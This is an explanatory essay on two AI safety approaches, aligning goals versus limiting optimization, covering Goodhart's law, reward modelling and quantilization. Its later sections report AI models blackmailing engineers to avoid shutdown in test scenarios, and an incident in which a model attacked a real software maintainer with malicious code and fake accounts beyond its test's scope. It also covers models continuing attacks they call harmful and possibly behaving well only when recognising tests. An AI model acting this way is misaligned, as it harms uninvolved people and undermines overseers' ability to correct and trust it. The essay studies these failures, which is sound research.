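# Aligning an AI's goals or limiting how hard it optimizes: two approaches to making powerful AI safe

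## How the alignment problem was divided in two

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Much of its theory deals with systems that search, meaning they consider possible actions, score each one by its expected results, and take one that scores well. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to keep such a system safe when the score leaves out something that matters: improving the score and restricting the search.

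*Mild optimization* gives the example of a request to paint one car pink. It is an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion of AI safety. If the designers turn the request into a score that counts pink cars, a system that maximizes the score has no reason to stop at one. It would paint every car it could reach and then build more, and a sufficiently powerful system would continue until it had turned all available matter into pink cars.

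An obvious patch is to make the score 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Extra cars then earn nothing, but the system can never be certain that it has succeeded, because the paint may have peeled or the camera may be faulty. A plan with a 0.9999 probability of success therefore outranks one with a 0.999 probability. If using more energy always raises the probability a little further, a maximizer will use all the energy it can get on a single car. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014) with an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, explains that such an agent always gains more by becoming more certain of its count than by stopping.

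Designers could repair the goal by spelling out, or having the system learn, what the request left unsaid: that the customer meant a particular car, and that nobody wants the neighbourhood dismantled for materials. They could instead repair the search by accepting a rough goal and building a system that paints the car and stops once it is reasonably confident that the car is pink. The LessWrong entry calls this mild optimization, and some authors call it soft optimization.

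### Goodhart's law and its four variants

An objective is the quantity by which a system ranks outcomes. The true objective is what the designers want, even if no one can write it down. In practice, a system pursues a proxy, an objective that only approximates the true one. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores on an objective. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model it with a threshold in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each possible state of the world *s* has a true value G(s) and a proxy score M(s). A regulator who cannot observe G allows only states where M(s) is at least *c*. Raising *c* increases the optimization pressure.

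The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law now covers any case in which a measure stops tracking what it stood for because someone optimizes it. In a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law and illustrated each with the correlation between height and basketball skill.

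Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for a proxy also selects for the proxy's errors. Height is a proxy for basketball ability, for example, but a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player, whose height Garrabrant gave as 6 feet 3 inches. In the simplest model, the proxy equals the true value plus noise. If the true value and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, an option that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected true value of only 2. One that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, so it is still the better choice. The shortfall is predictable and mild, and Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it affects every inexact measure.

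In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The relationship can fail because a simple formula fits the observed range only while the terms it omits are small, and selection moves to where they are large. It can also fail because the world follows a different rule beyond some boundary, as wind speed does above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

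Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a person who wants to grow taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, may learn to reward length itself. Training a language model against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

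In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits the proxy to serve its own goals. For example, if height is the proxy for basketball ability, aspiring professional players can lie about their height. In AI, the other agent may be the system being tested. If good behaviour during training is the proxy for good behaviour in general, a system with different goals can behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue those goals instead.

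Demski and Garrabrant (2019) write in *Embedded Agency* that these mechanisms tend to appear as optimization power increases, first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A proxy can therefore pass every test under weak optimization and still fail abruptly when optimization is stronger.

The remedies also differ, which matters for choosing between fixing the goal and limiting the search. When the only problem is regressional, Garrabrant recommends taking the highest-scoring option anyway, since limiting the search would only lose value. A limit naturally suits extremal Goodhart, for which Garrabrant recommends an option that scores well but not so well that it falls outside familiar conditions. One way to find such an option is quantilization, which picks at random among the better actions from a trusted set. Avoiding causal errors requires knowing what causes what. Garrabrant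 had no plan worth recommending for adversarial errors. A correct goal would deal with all four, because, as Demski and Garrabrant note, none of them arises in a system that optimizes directly for what people want.

Garrabrant's four types describe how a proxy fails, but not how much harm follows. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimizing the proxy is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does damage. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how likely very large gaps between the goal and the proxy are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the four-way taxonomy as useful but not yet a full formalization, and instead classifies cases by the strength of the effect.

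### The agendas of 2014 and 2016

The division between getting an AI's goals right and staying safe if they are wrong took its standard form at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divided the problem into three parts rather than two: how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals it has, how to specify beneficial goals (value specification), and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes (error tolerance). Most of the agenda concerns the first part, which includes decision theory and reasoning under logical uncertainty.

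Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem of value specification with a system that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. The operators meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but that meaning depends on shared human knowledge that nobody has written out. A system could also understand what its operators meant and not act on it, just as humans understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but still use contraceptives. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a system must both learn its operators' preferences and be motivated to act on them. It could still learn the wrong preferences from its training data. If a training set labels happy humans as good and suffering humans as bad, the simplest rule that fits may favour human-shaped machines that imitate happiness. The system would need to notice that its data are ambiguous and ask for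 clarification.

When Soares and Fallenstein wrote about error tolerance in 2014, they were mainly concerned with corrigibility rather than with limiting search. A corrigible system does not resist correction or shutdown. They also discussed giving a system an incentive to have little impact on the world. They doubted that simple penalties for deception would work, because a capable system could mislead its designers in ways their technical definition of deception did not cover.

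In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set reliable agent design aside and organized eight research topics around the remaining two parts, value specification and error tolerance. Work on value specification would make it easier to express intended goals as objective functions. Work on error tolerance would produce systems that avoid large side effects and harmful incentives even when the objective is somewhat wrong. The paper gives the example of a team that asks a machine-learning system for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might welcome a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but object to a plan that spreads robotic laboratories across the landscape and wrecks the biosphere, even if they found a cure sooner.

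Taylor and colleagues explicitly assigned only two items. They placed ambiguity identification under value specification and corrigibility, which they treated as part of averting instrumental incentives, under error tolerance. This report places the other topics below according to their purpose.

| Research topic | What it would give a system | Closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | The ability to notice when training data do not settle a case, and to ask | Value specification |
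| Robust human imitation | The goal of doing what a trusted human would have done | Value specification |
| Informed oversight | Actions that a human overseer can assess accurately | Both |
| Generalizable environmental goals | Goals about the world itself rather than about sensor readings | Value specification |
| Conservative concepts | Learned concepts that exclude strange edge cases | Error tolerance, with some of both |
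| Impact measures | A penalty on unnecessary side effects | Error tolerance |
| Mild optimization | A tendency to stop once the goal is well enough achieved | Error tolerance |
| Averting instrumental incentives | No default incentive to deceive operators or compete for resources | Error tolerance |

Some topics, such as conservative concepts, are hard to assign to one approach. Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and then has to make one. Its designers want a fairly average screwdriver, but a minuscule one might satisfy the learned definition and cost less. Teaching the system a concept that excludes minuscule screwdrivers improves its goal and also keeps it away from extremes, as a limit on optimization does. Taylor and colleagues warned that the line between the two research goals "can be blurry", and gave a more general reason: people value protection from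 catastrophic programming errors, so a complete statement of human values would include caution.

Goal alignment is the current name for trying to give a system the goals its designers intend, and it covers what the older agendas called value specification. Limiting optimization is narrower than error tolerance. It restricts how hard, or in what way, a system searches, so it includes mild optimization, impact measures and part of the work on conservative concepts. It excludes corrigibility, because a corrigible system could search as hard as its hardware allows and still let its operators switch it off.

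Few researchers treat the two approaches as mutually exclusive. Taylor and colleagues wanted progress on both. *Mild optimization* recommends making every part of a system as free of flaws as possible, then adding fallbacks in case any remain. A later essay, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, combines the ideas differently. It proposes AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways, and argues that this leaves far more room for error than giving an AI long-term goals that people would be happy to see it optimize extremely hard.

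### Divisions that resemble this one

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses a different pair of categories, capability control and motivation selection. The wiki entry *Capability control method* defines capability control as restricting what an AI can do. Its methods include boxing (confining the system), incentives, stunting (deliberately weakening it) and tripwires (tests that reveal dangerous behaviour). Motivation selection restricts what an AI wants to do. *Superintelligence 14*, from the same reading-group notes, lists four ways to do this: writing values directly into the system, giving it a procedure for working out what people value, starting from a creature with good motives and making it smarter, and limiting the system's interests to a small part of the world ("domesticity").

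Goal alignment and limiting optimization do not correspond exactly to motivation selection and capability control. Bostrom counts domesticity as a way of choosing motives, while Soares and Fallenstein discuss the same idea under error tolerance. Mild optimization does not fit neatly under capability control either. A mild optimizer may be able to take over every paint factory in the country and still not do so, because its way of choosing actions does not push it towards the highest possible score. Stunting is a closer fit, since a weak system searches weakly whatever its design. Taylor and colleagues observed that many systems of their day were mild optimizers because they were weak, and that designers could rely on this weakness less as capabilities grew.

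Debate over the word "alignment" produced two more ways to divide the problem. The first separates definition, which means specifying the behaviour people want, from optimization, which means finding a way to obtain it. The researcher Paul Christiano uses "alignment" narrowly, calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. His usage suggests a second division, into motivation and competence, in which researchers build a system that is trying to help and then make it capable enough to succeed. Supporters of this second scheme argue that a small error in a definition can be disastrous under Goodhart's law, whereas a well-meaning but clumsy system will probably make smaller mistakes. Critics object that it treats some urgent problems as matters of competence, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Neither scheme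 includes making a system search less hard. "Optimization" in the first scheme means the task of producing the desired behaviour, and nobody in that debate proposes to restrict it.

Outer and inner alignment are both parts of goal alignment. Outer alignment is the match between the true objective and the objective designers use in training. Inner alignment is the match between that training objective and the one the trained system pursues. If designers reward a painting robot whenever a camera sees pink, the robot could earn the reward by painting the lens, which is an outer failure. If they correctly reward it for painting the car the customer names, but that car is always the one nearest the door during training, the robot may learn to paint whichever car is nearest the door, which is an inner failure. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related but more dangerous problem, in which a search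 over a rich enough space of solutions can find one that is itself an optimizer, with its own goals and an incentive to look aligned. In all these cases, the system pursues something other than the true objective, and the fix is to make what it pursues match that objective.

Goal alignment assumes that designers can get a system's objective close enough to the true one that strong optimization is safe. Limiting optimization assumes that some error in the objective will remain, and that designers can define and maintain a restriction on the system's search that makes the error tolerable while leaving the system useful.

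## The case for getting the goal right

Suppose the robot from the pink-car example has its customer's wishes as its objective. As it gets better at predicting people, it makes fewer mistakes about which car they meant and which shade of pink. As it gets better at planning, it finds cheaper paint and finishes sooner. It doesn't dismantle the neighbourhood, because doing so would score badly on its objective. Nobody needs to stop it from searching for the best plan, since the plan it rates best is also the one the customer would prefer. The main attraction of goal alignment is that a system with the right goal becomes safer and more useful as it grows more capable, rather than more dangerous as it would with the wrong goal.

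A limit on optimization leaves the wrong goal in place. A robot whose goal is to have as many pink cars as possible still ranks a world full of them above a world with one, and only the limit keeps it from acting on that ranking. Its designers have to preserve the limit as the robot learns, as other people copy and modify it, and as it helps design its successor. A limit also rules out good plans along with bad ones. A system that searches for a Parkinson's treatment and stops at the first adequate drug may miss a cure that a harder search would have found.

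All of this depends on having the right goal, and supporters do not claim that this problem is solved. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach on ideal reflection over those that a median human would reach, but he is still very worried about future systems.

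Getting the goal right involves two tasks. Specifying a goal means expressing what designers want in a form that training can use. Instilling it means getting the trained system to act on it, including in situations that training did not cover. The two correspond roughly to outer and inner alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, gives most of his attention to instilling. His plan has four steps:

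1. Make the AI follow instructions in situations where it could not do serious harm by disobeying.
2. Make sure that it is not faking this obedience.
3. Study how its behaviour generalizes until there is good reason to expect the same obedience where it could do serious harm.
4. Give it instructions that rule out harmful behaviour in those situations.

Only the last step concerns specification.

### How designers set a goal

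One proposal is for the AI to learn the goal from people instead of having designers write it down. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have and updates those probabilities as it watches the human act. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability that its customer cares about the neighbours' cars, then sees the customer move one out of range of the spray. If a customer who cares would do this 80% of the time and one who does not would do it 10% of the time, the probability that this customer cares rises to 89%.

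*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by the same researchers, showed that uncertainty about the goal also gives the robot a reason to accept correction. Suppose the robot thinks a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the customer and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot proposes the plan and lets the customer veto it, and the customer always judges correctly, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the robot prefers to leave the decision to the customer.

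This preference depends on the numbers. If the customer decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth only 0.5, and the robot expects to do better by going ahead. It also gains less from asking as it becomes more certain. That is harmless if it has learned the right reward function, but if the right one was never among its hypotheses, it can become confident in a wrong one and stop accepting correction. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) describes this failure. Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of preferences. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player or may be letting a child win, and a robot cannot tell which without assumptions about how people make mistakes.

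Developers of language models rely more on human comparisons of responses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear duplicate photos out of a folder. Response A lists the duplicates and asks before deleting them, while response B deletes them straight away. A rater prefers A. The developer's reward model gives each response a score *r*, currently 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference into the probability that a rater prefers A:

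P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here the probability is 0.35, so the reward model has predicted the wrong choice. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the negative logarithm of this probability. That pushes A's score up and B's score down, each in proportion to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. If the reward model had already given A a 95% chance, this factor would have been only 0.05. All the reward model's scores come from the same weights, so the update also shifts its scores for other requests, such as emptying an inbox.

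Suppose that after many comparisons the reward model scores A at 1.1 and B at −0.3, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a rater prefers A. The developer then has the assistant write responses, which the reward model scores, and uses reinforcement learning to change the assistant's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the assistant's behaviour departs from what it was before this stage. If *β* is the strength of the penalty, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score. An assistant that used to choose A 30% of the time and B 70% would then choose A 63% of the time if *β* is 1, and 88% if *β* is 0.5. The KL penalty is a limit on optimization, so the usual method already combines the two approaches.

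No one told the assistant why answer A was better. The rater may have wanted the assistant to ask before doing anything irreversible, or may just have liked the longer answer. If the reward model learned the wrong reason, the assistant can learn to exploit the error, which is called reward hacking.

A written constitution supplies the missing reasons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticize its own answers against a list of principles and revise them, then trained it on the revisions. For harmlessness, they also replaced human raters with a model that compared responses by the same principles. A principle about irreversible actions covers photos, inboxes and databases without a separate comparison for each. Anthropic has since written a longer constitution that describes how its Claude models should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026),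 Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues describe one way to turn it into training data. They split the constitution into sections and, for each section, had Claude write a difficult request for help, improve the request and draft an answer. Claude then rewrote the answer to fit the section as closely as possible.

### Three arguments that specification is easier than researchers feared

For years the standard worry was that human values are too complicated to specify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, illustrated this in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) with a machine that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building. The machine grants the wish by blowing up the building, which moves her outside. Each correction to the wish leaves out something else.

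In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models had largely overcome this difficulty. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, at least in ordinary situations. It would object, for example, to a plan to paint a car by dismantling the neighbourhood. Barnett argued that humans now had a usable function from described outcomes to moral judgements, well before superintelligence, and that MIRI's writings had led readers to expect such a function to be very hard to obtain. He did not claim that MIRI had predicted a superintelligence would misunderstand people.

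Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had been concerned with a system's preferences, not its predictions. Any system capable enough to be dangerous will predict what humans approve of, because humans are part of the world it models. It can do this without sharing their preferences, just as a con artist can understand what a victim wants without wanting it too. Soares and Fallenstein had drawn the same distinction in 2014.

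The reply is correct about instilling values, but it does not fully answer Barnett, whose claim was about specification. A developer can use one model's judgements to train another, which is roughly what constitutional training does, and nobody had anything comparable in 2007. It is still unclear how reliable those judgements remain under optimization pressure. A model's agreement with people on ordinary cases is weak evidence that it has correctly judged a plan that a search picked from millions because the model scored it highest. This problem is the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and the theorems on imperfect proxies address how much it matters.

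Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, disputes the assumption that values have to survive such a search. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise him to care about her evaluation of how hard he works, or to care about working hard. In the first case, her judgement has to withstand every scheme he can think of, including attempts to deceive her. In the second, he has no reason to look for plans that only seem like hard work, because he would not want to carry them out.

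Turner describes a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Someone who likes sweets buys them when passing a shop and thinks of them when hungry. A person who lost one of these habits would still like sweets, so values can tolerate many small imperfections. Nothing in the person's brain computes a total score for sweets that a search for plans could push to an absurd extreme. The person's values guide that search instead of being what it maximizes. Turner adds that a system able to think about its own thinking will avoid lines of thought that it expects to mislead it. For example, a system that wants diamonds can predict that fooling its own diamond detector would yield no diamonds.

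Critics reply that Turner has moved the difficulty from judging plans to instilling the right values. A son might come to value difficult courses, enrol in harder and harder ones and get worse and worse marks. Designers who mean to reward a system for making diamonds might instead reward it for pictures of diamonds or for any clear, pretty stone. Losing one habit out of thousands does little harm, but a wrong value directs the system's whole search towards the wrong thing. Turner's supporters answer that both designs face this risk, and that a system built to please a judge faces a second one, because it gains by deceiving the judge.

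Even a system with nearly the right value can unintentionally push that value into borderline cases. A diamond-making AI with a vast fleet of factories would have reason to consider a process that saves a little energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. It would then have to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. With each further saving, the answer becomes less clear. Turner gives good reason to think that values need less precision if the system is not trying to beat an outside judge. But developers would still need to instil roughly the right values, and searching hard would still lead the system to cases where it is unclear how those values apply.

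Roger Dearnaley argues in *Requirements for a STEM-Capable AGI Value Learner* (2023) that an AI must be able to do science and engineering to threaten humanity. That requires it to weigh rival hypotheses, identify where its models become unreliable, and account for the fact that the option that looks best among many probably owes part of its score to error. A value learner treats its understanding of human values as another hypothesis, so it can apply the same skills there.

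A simple calculation shows how this could protect the learner. Suppose the true values of plans vary around zero with a variance of 4, and the learner estimates each value with some error. Its best guess at the true value is the estimate multiplied by 4 / (4 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the error. For a familiar plan with an estimate of 5 and an error variance of 1, the best guess is 4. For a bizarre plan with an estimate of 20 and an error variance of 36, it is only 2, so the learner chooses the familiar plan. The learner's goal and its uncertainty together make it cautious without any added limit, and it becomes less cautious as it collects evidence.

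The correction is only as good as the learner's estimate of its own error. If it wrongly gives the bizarre plan an error variance of 1, that plan is worth 16 and wins easily. A search through enough plans will tend to find plans with this kind of mistake. Feedback is also worse than in engineering. A badly designed bridge falls down, but people who receive a flattering and misleading report may be pleased with it, which then counts as evidence that the report was good.

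Dearnaley's argument also applies only to a system that already wants to find out what people value. A robot with the fixed goal of counting pink cars could be an excellent scientist and have no reason to doubt its goal. So his argument, like Barnett's, makes it look easier to specify the right goal, but no easier to instill it in a system. Turner's argument reduces the precision that both tasks require.

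### Instilling values in practice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of chat, so it did not fully cover situations where the models acted on their own with software tools. They think that in those situations a model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. Since the developers already knew that Claude should not blackmail anyone, the experiments were mainly about how to instill values.

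Researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and then measured how often it misbehaved. They averaged the results of three tests that gave it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals to misbehave in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
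| Refusals in such dilemmas, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of refusals with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the 15% row all showed the right behaviour in situations much like the tests, but training on them helped far less than training on examples that also gave good reasons. The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger, even though the dilemmas were the user's and not the AI's. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like the tests generalised less reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5,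 which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

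These are strong results for goal alignment, because a small amount of data about principles changed behaviour in situations the data did not describe. But the same work gives some support to Yudkowsky's distinction, because a model can learn what Claude's values are without fully adopting them as its own. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when the researchers asked "what does Claude think" than when they asked "what do you think", and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

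Other findings from Anthropic and its fellows programme conflict on how far such training carries over. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the failures and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

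The two accounts may be compatible because Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had already defined and could measure with public benchmarks. The agents only had to instil behavior that someone else had specified. Lindsey was writing about character, which is supposed to guide a model in situations that nobody listed in advance. He also cites attacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, as reasons for his team to investigate what models are thinking when they misbehave.

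One of those attacks happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The test asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber-misuse safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

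Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. On long tasks, a model's earlier work is periodically condensed into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers edited this summary just before the model submitted its malicious code, inserting up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

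With about four of these edits, most of Mythos 5's answers stated that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25. Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked despite stating, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

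This is close to the situation Yudkowsky described in reply to Barnett. The model could apply the relevant value correctly when asked, so the main failure was in instilling it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. By May 2026, Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but they did not prevent the problem in Mythos 5, which came out in June.

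Specification may also have failed in the training rewards, which are less visible than the constitution. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep in their projects. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers identified supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They suspect that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it relied on convenient false beliefs, but they had no access to the training data to check this. If they are right, some of the rewards encouraged different values from the intended ones set out in the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack in settings that encourage it, and that developers still needed a way to make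 all rewards consistent with the constitution.

Later Anthropic models did much better. In 100 other simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognizing the test.

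## The case for limiting optimization

Developers who cannot tell whether a model has good values or has only recognized a test have reason to want a system that is safe either way. The argument for limiting optimization has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Any goal that designers write down or train into a system will contain errors.
2. Strong optimization tends to find the actions for which those errors are largest.
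3. Designers cannot find all the errors beforehand.
4. Many useful tasks need only moderate optimization.
5. Limiting optimization therefore buys safety that better specification cannot yet supply.

Few researchers on either side dispute that an AI's goals will contain errors. The case for limiting optimization depends most on the second premise, that searching harder can make those errors harmful. If they stayed harmless however hard the system searched, it would need no limit. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this premise with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People rate the outcome 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The AI has learned the first three ratings correctly but rates the crash at 1.

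One of the search models in the paper has the same form as training with a KL penalty. It makes each outcome's probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(k × rating), where *k* is the optimizing power. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25% when *k* is 0, 31% when it is 1, 70% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 50.

Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no outcome as perfect, one wrong rating can be enough for strong optimization to bring about the worst outcome. The theorem shows that such an error is possible, not that training is likely to produce it. An AI whose only error was to rate the crash at 0.1 would still run the junction perfectly. The example also supports the third premise, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A junction with 20 switches has about a million, and testers who try a few thousand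 of them will probably miss a single bad rating.

Roger Dearnaley answered the second premise by arguing that a capable learner would discount scores it had reason to distrust. *AISC team report* (2023), from a project Jeremy Gillen ran at AI Safety Camp, agrees with him in theory. In practice, however, a system can only estimate how reliable its scores are and then optimizes that estimate, which is another proxy. Abram Demski makes a similar point in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, asking why a mixture of imperfect proxies should be safe to optimize if none of them is safe alone.

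The fourth premise is the most open to doubt. Painting a car does not require searching for the best possible plan, but people also want AI for much harder work. In *AGI ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that he sees no way for everyone to retreat to weak, safe problems. Gillen co-wrote *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024), which considers AI that could greatly speed up science on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Such work involves many new and varied obstacles, and the report argues that a system able to overcome them would probably pursue unwanted goals, even with significant countermeasures.

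### From training errors to a limit

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from ordinary facts about machine learning that optimization needs a limit. It starts with the assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, which it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Three kinds of error make this assumption false. Suppose a robot has to recognize its customer's car, and the best conceivable program would be wrong 1% of the time. The best program that the robot's neural network can represent is wrong 2% of the time, so the approximation error is 1 percentage point. The network that best fits the training photos is wrong 5% of the time, because the photos are only a sample of what the robot will meet, so the estimation error is 3 points. Training stops before it finds that network and produces one that is wrong 6% of the time, so the optimization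 error is 1 point.

Maier and colleagues consider estimation error the most serious kind of error because it changes what the model learns to do. A model that learns to recognize insects from outdoor photos may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when an insect appears on a different background. This can happen because many rules fit the same photos and only a few are right.

Misspecification would remain even if training worked perfectly, because training needs an explicit mathematical objective, whereas human preferences are vague and depend on context. Learning the objective from human ratings does not avoid the problem, since the reward model is itself trained and has the same three kinds of error. Maier and colleagues add that a single person's choices are often too inconsistent for any one score to represent, so there may be no exact true objective to specify.

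Maier and colleagues discuss theorems on Goodhart's law in which the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps between the proxy and the true objective are. Nobody can write down the true objective, so nobody can measure those gaps or know in advance at what point further optimization will start to do harm. They think that such a point plausibly exists by default, because a proxy for complex preferences leaves many things unconstrained and the gap can grow in any of them. The damage could be irreversible, because a system that acts on its own would also score higher if it avoided shutdown and correction. They conclude that developers need a "principled limit" on optimization. Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict what the model can represent.

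The claim about the default is weaker than the steps before it. The theorems cover particular families of distributions, some of them benign. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, the true value keeps rising as the proxy is optimized if the true value and the error are both normally distributed and the true value varies more than the error. The paper recommends studying how often extreme proxy scores occur in real applications. Designers can observe those scores, which would give them some evidence about which case they are in, but only for options they have already tried.

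The proposed remedy also has gaps. If nobody can locate the breaking point, we can't tell whether a given margin stops short of it. One of the two limits, using a smaller network, increases approximation error, which is one of the errors the argument began with. The other, early stopping, is more promising because a model that fits its training data less closely sometimes does better on new cases. (Optimization error can therefore be negative, although Maier and colleagues state that it cannot.) But both limits apply only to training, so a model whose training stopped early could still search very hard for plans once it was in use.

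### Setting the limit by the reliability of the goal

A limit on the search for plans needs a rule for how hard to search. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposed to base this rule on how reliable the proxy has proved. Designers start with a base distribution, such as the plans that a human might carry out. They collect ratings for some of these plans and train the system to predict the ratings, holding back some rated plans to measure its accuracy. The more accurate its predictions are, the more selective the system may be when it chooses a plan.

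Suppose that plans have true values between 0 and 1, and that the system is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution. The average scoring error among the plans it picks is at most 1/*q* times the average error on ordinary plans. The average true value of those picks is therefore at least their average score minus that maximum error. The table uses invented scores.

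| The system picks from | Average score | Guaranteed value if the average error is 0.01 | Guaranteed value if the average error is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% of plans | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.648 |
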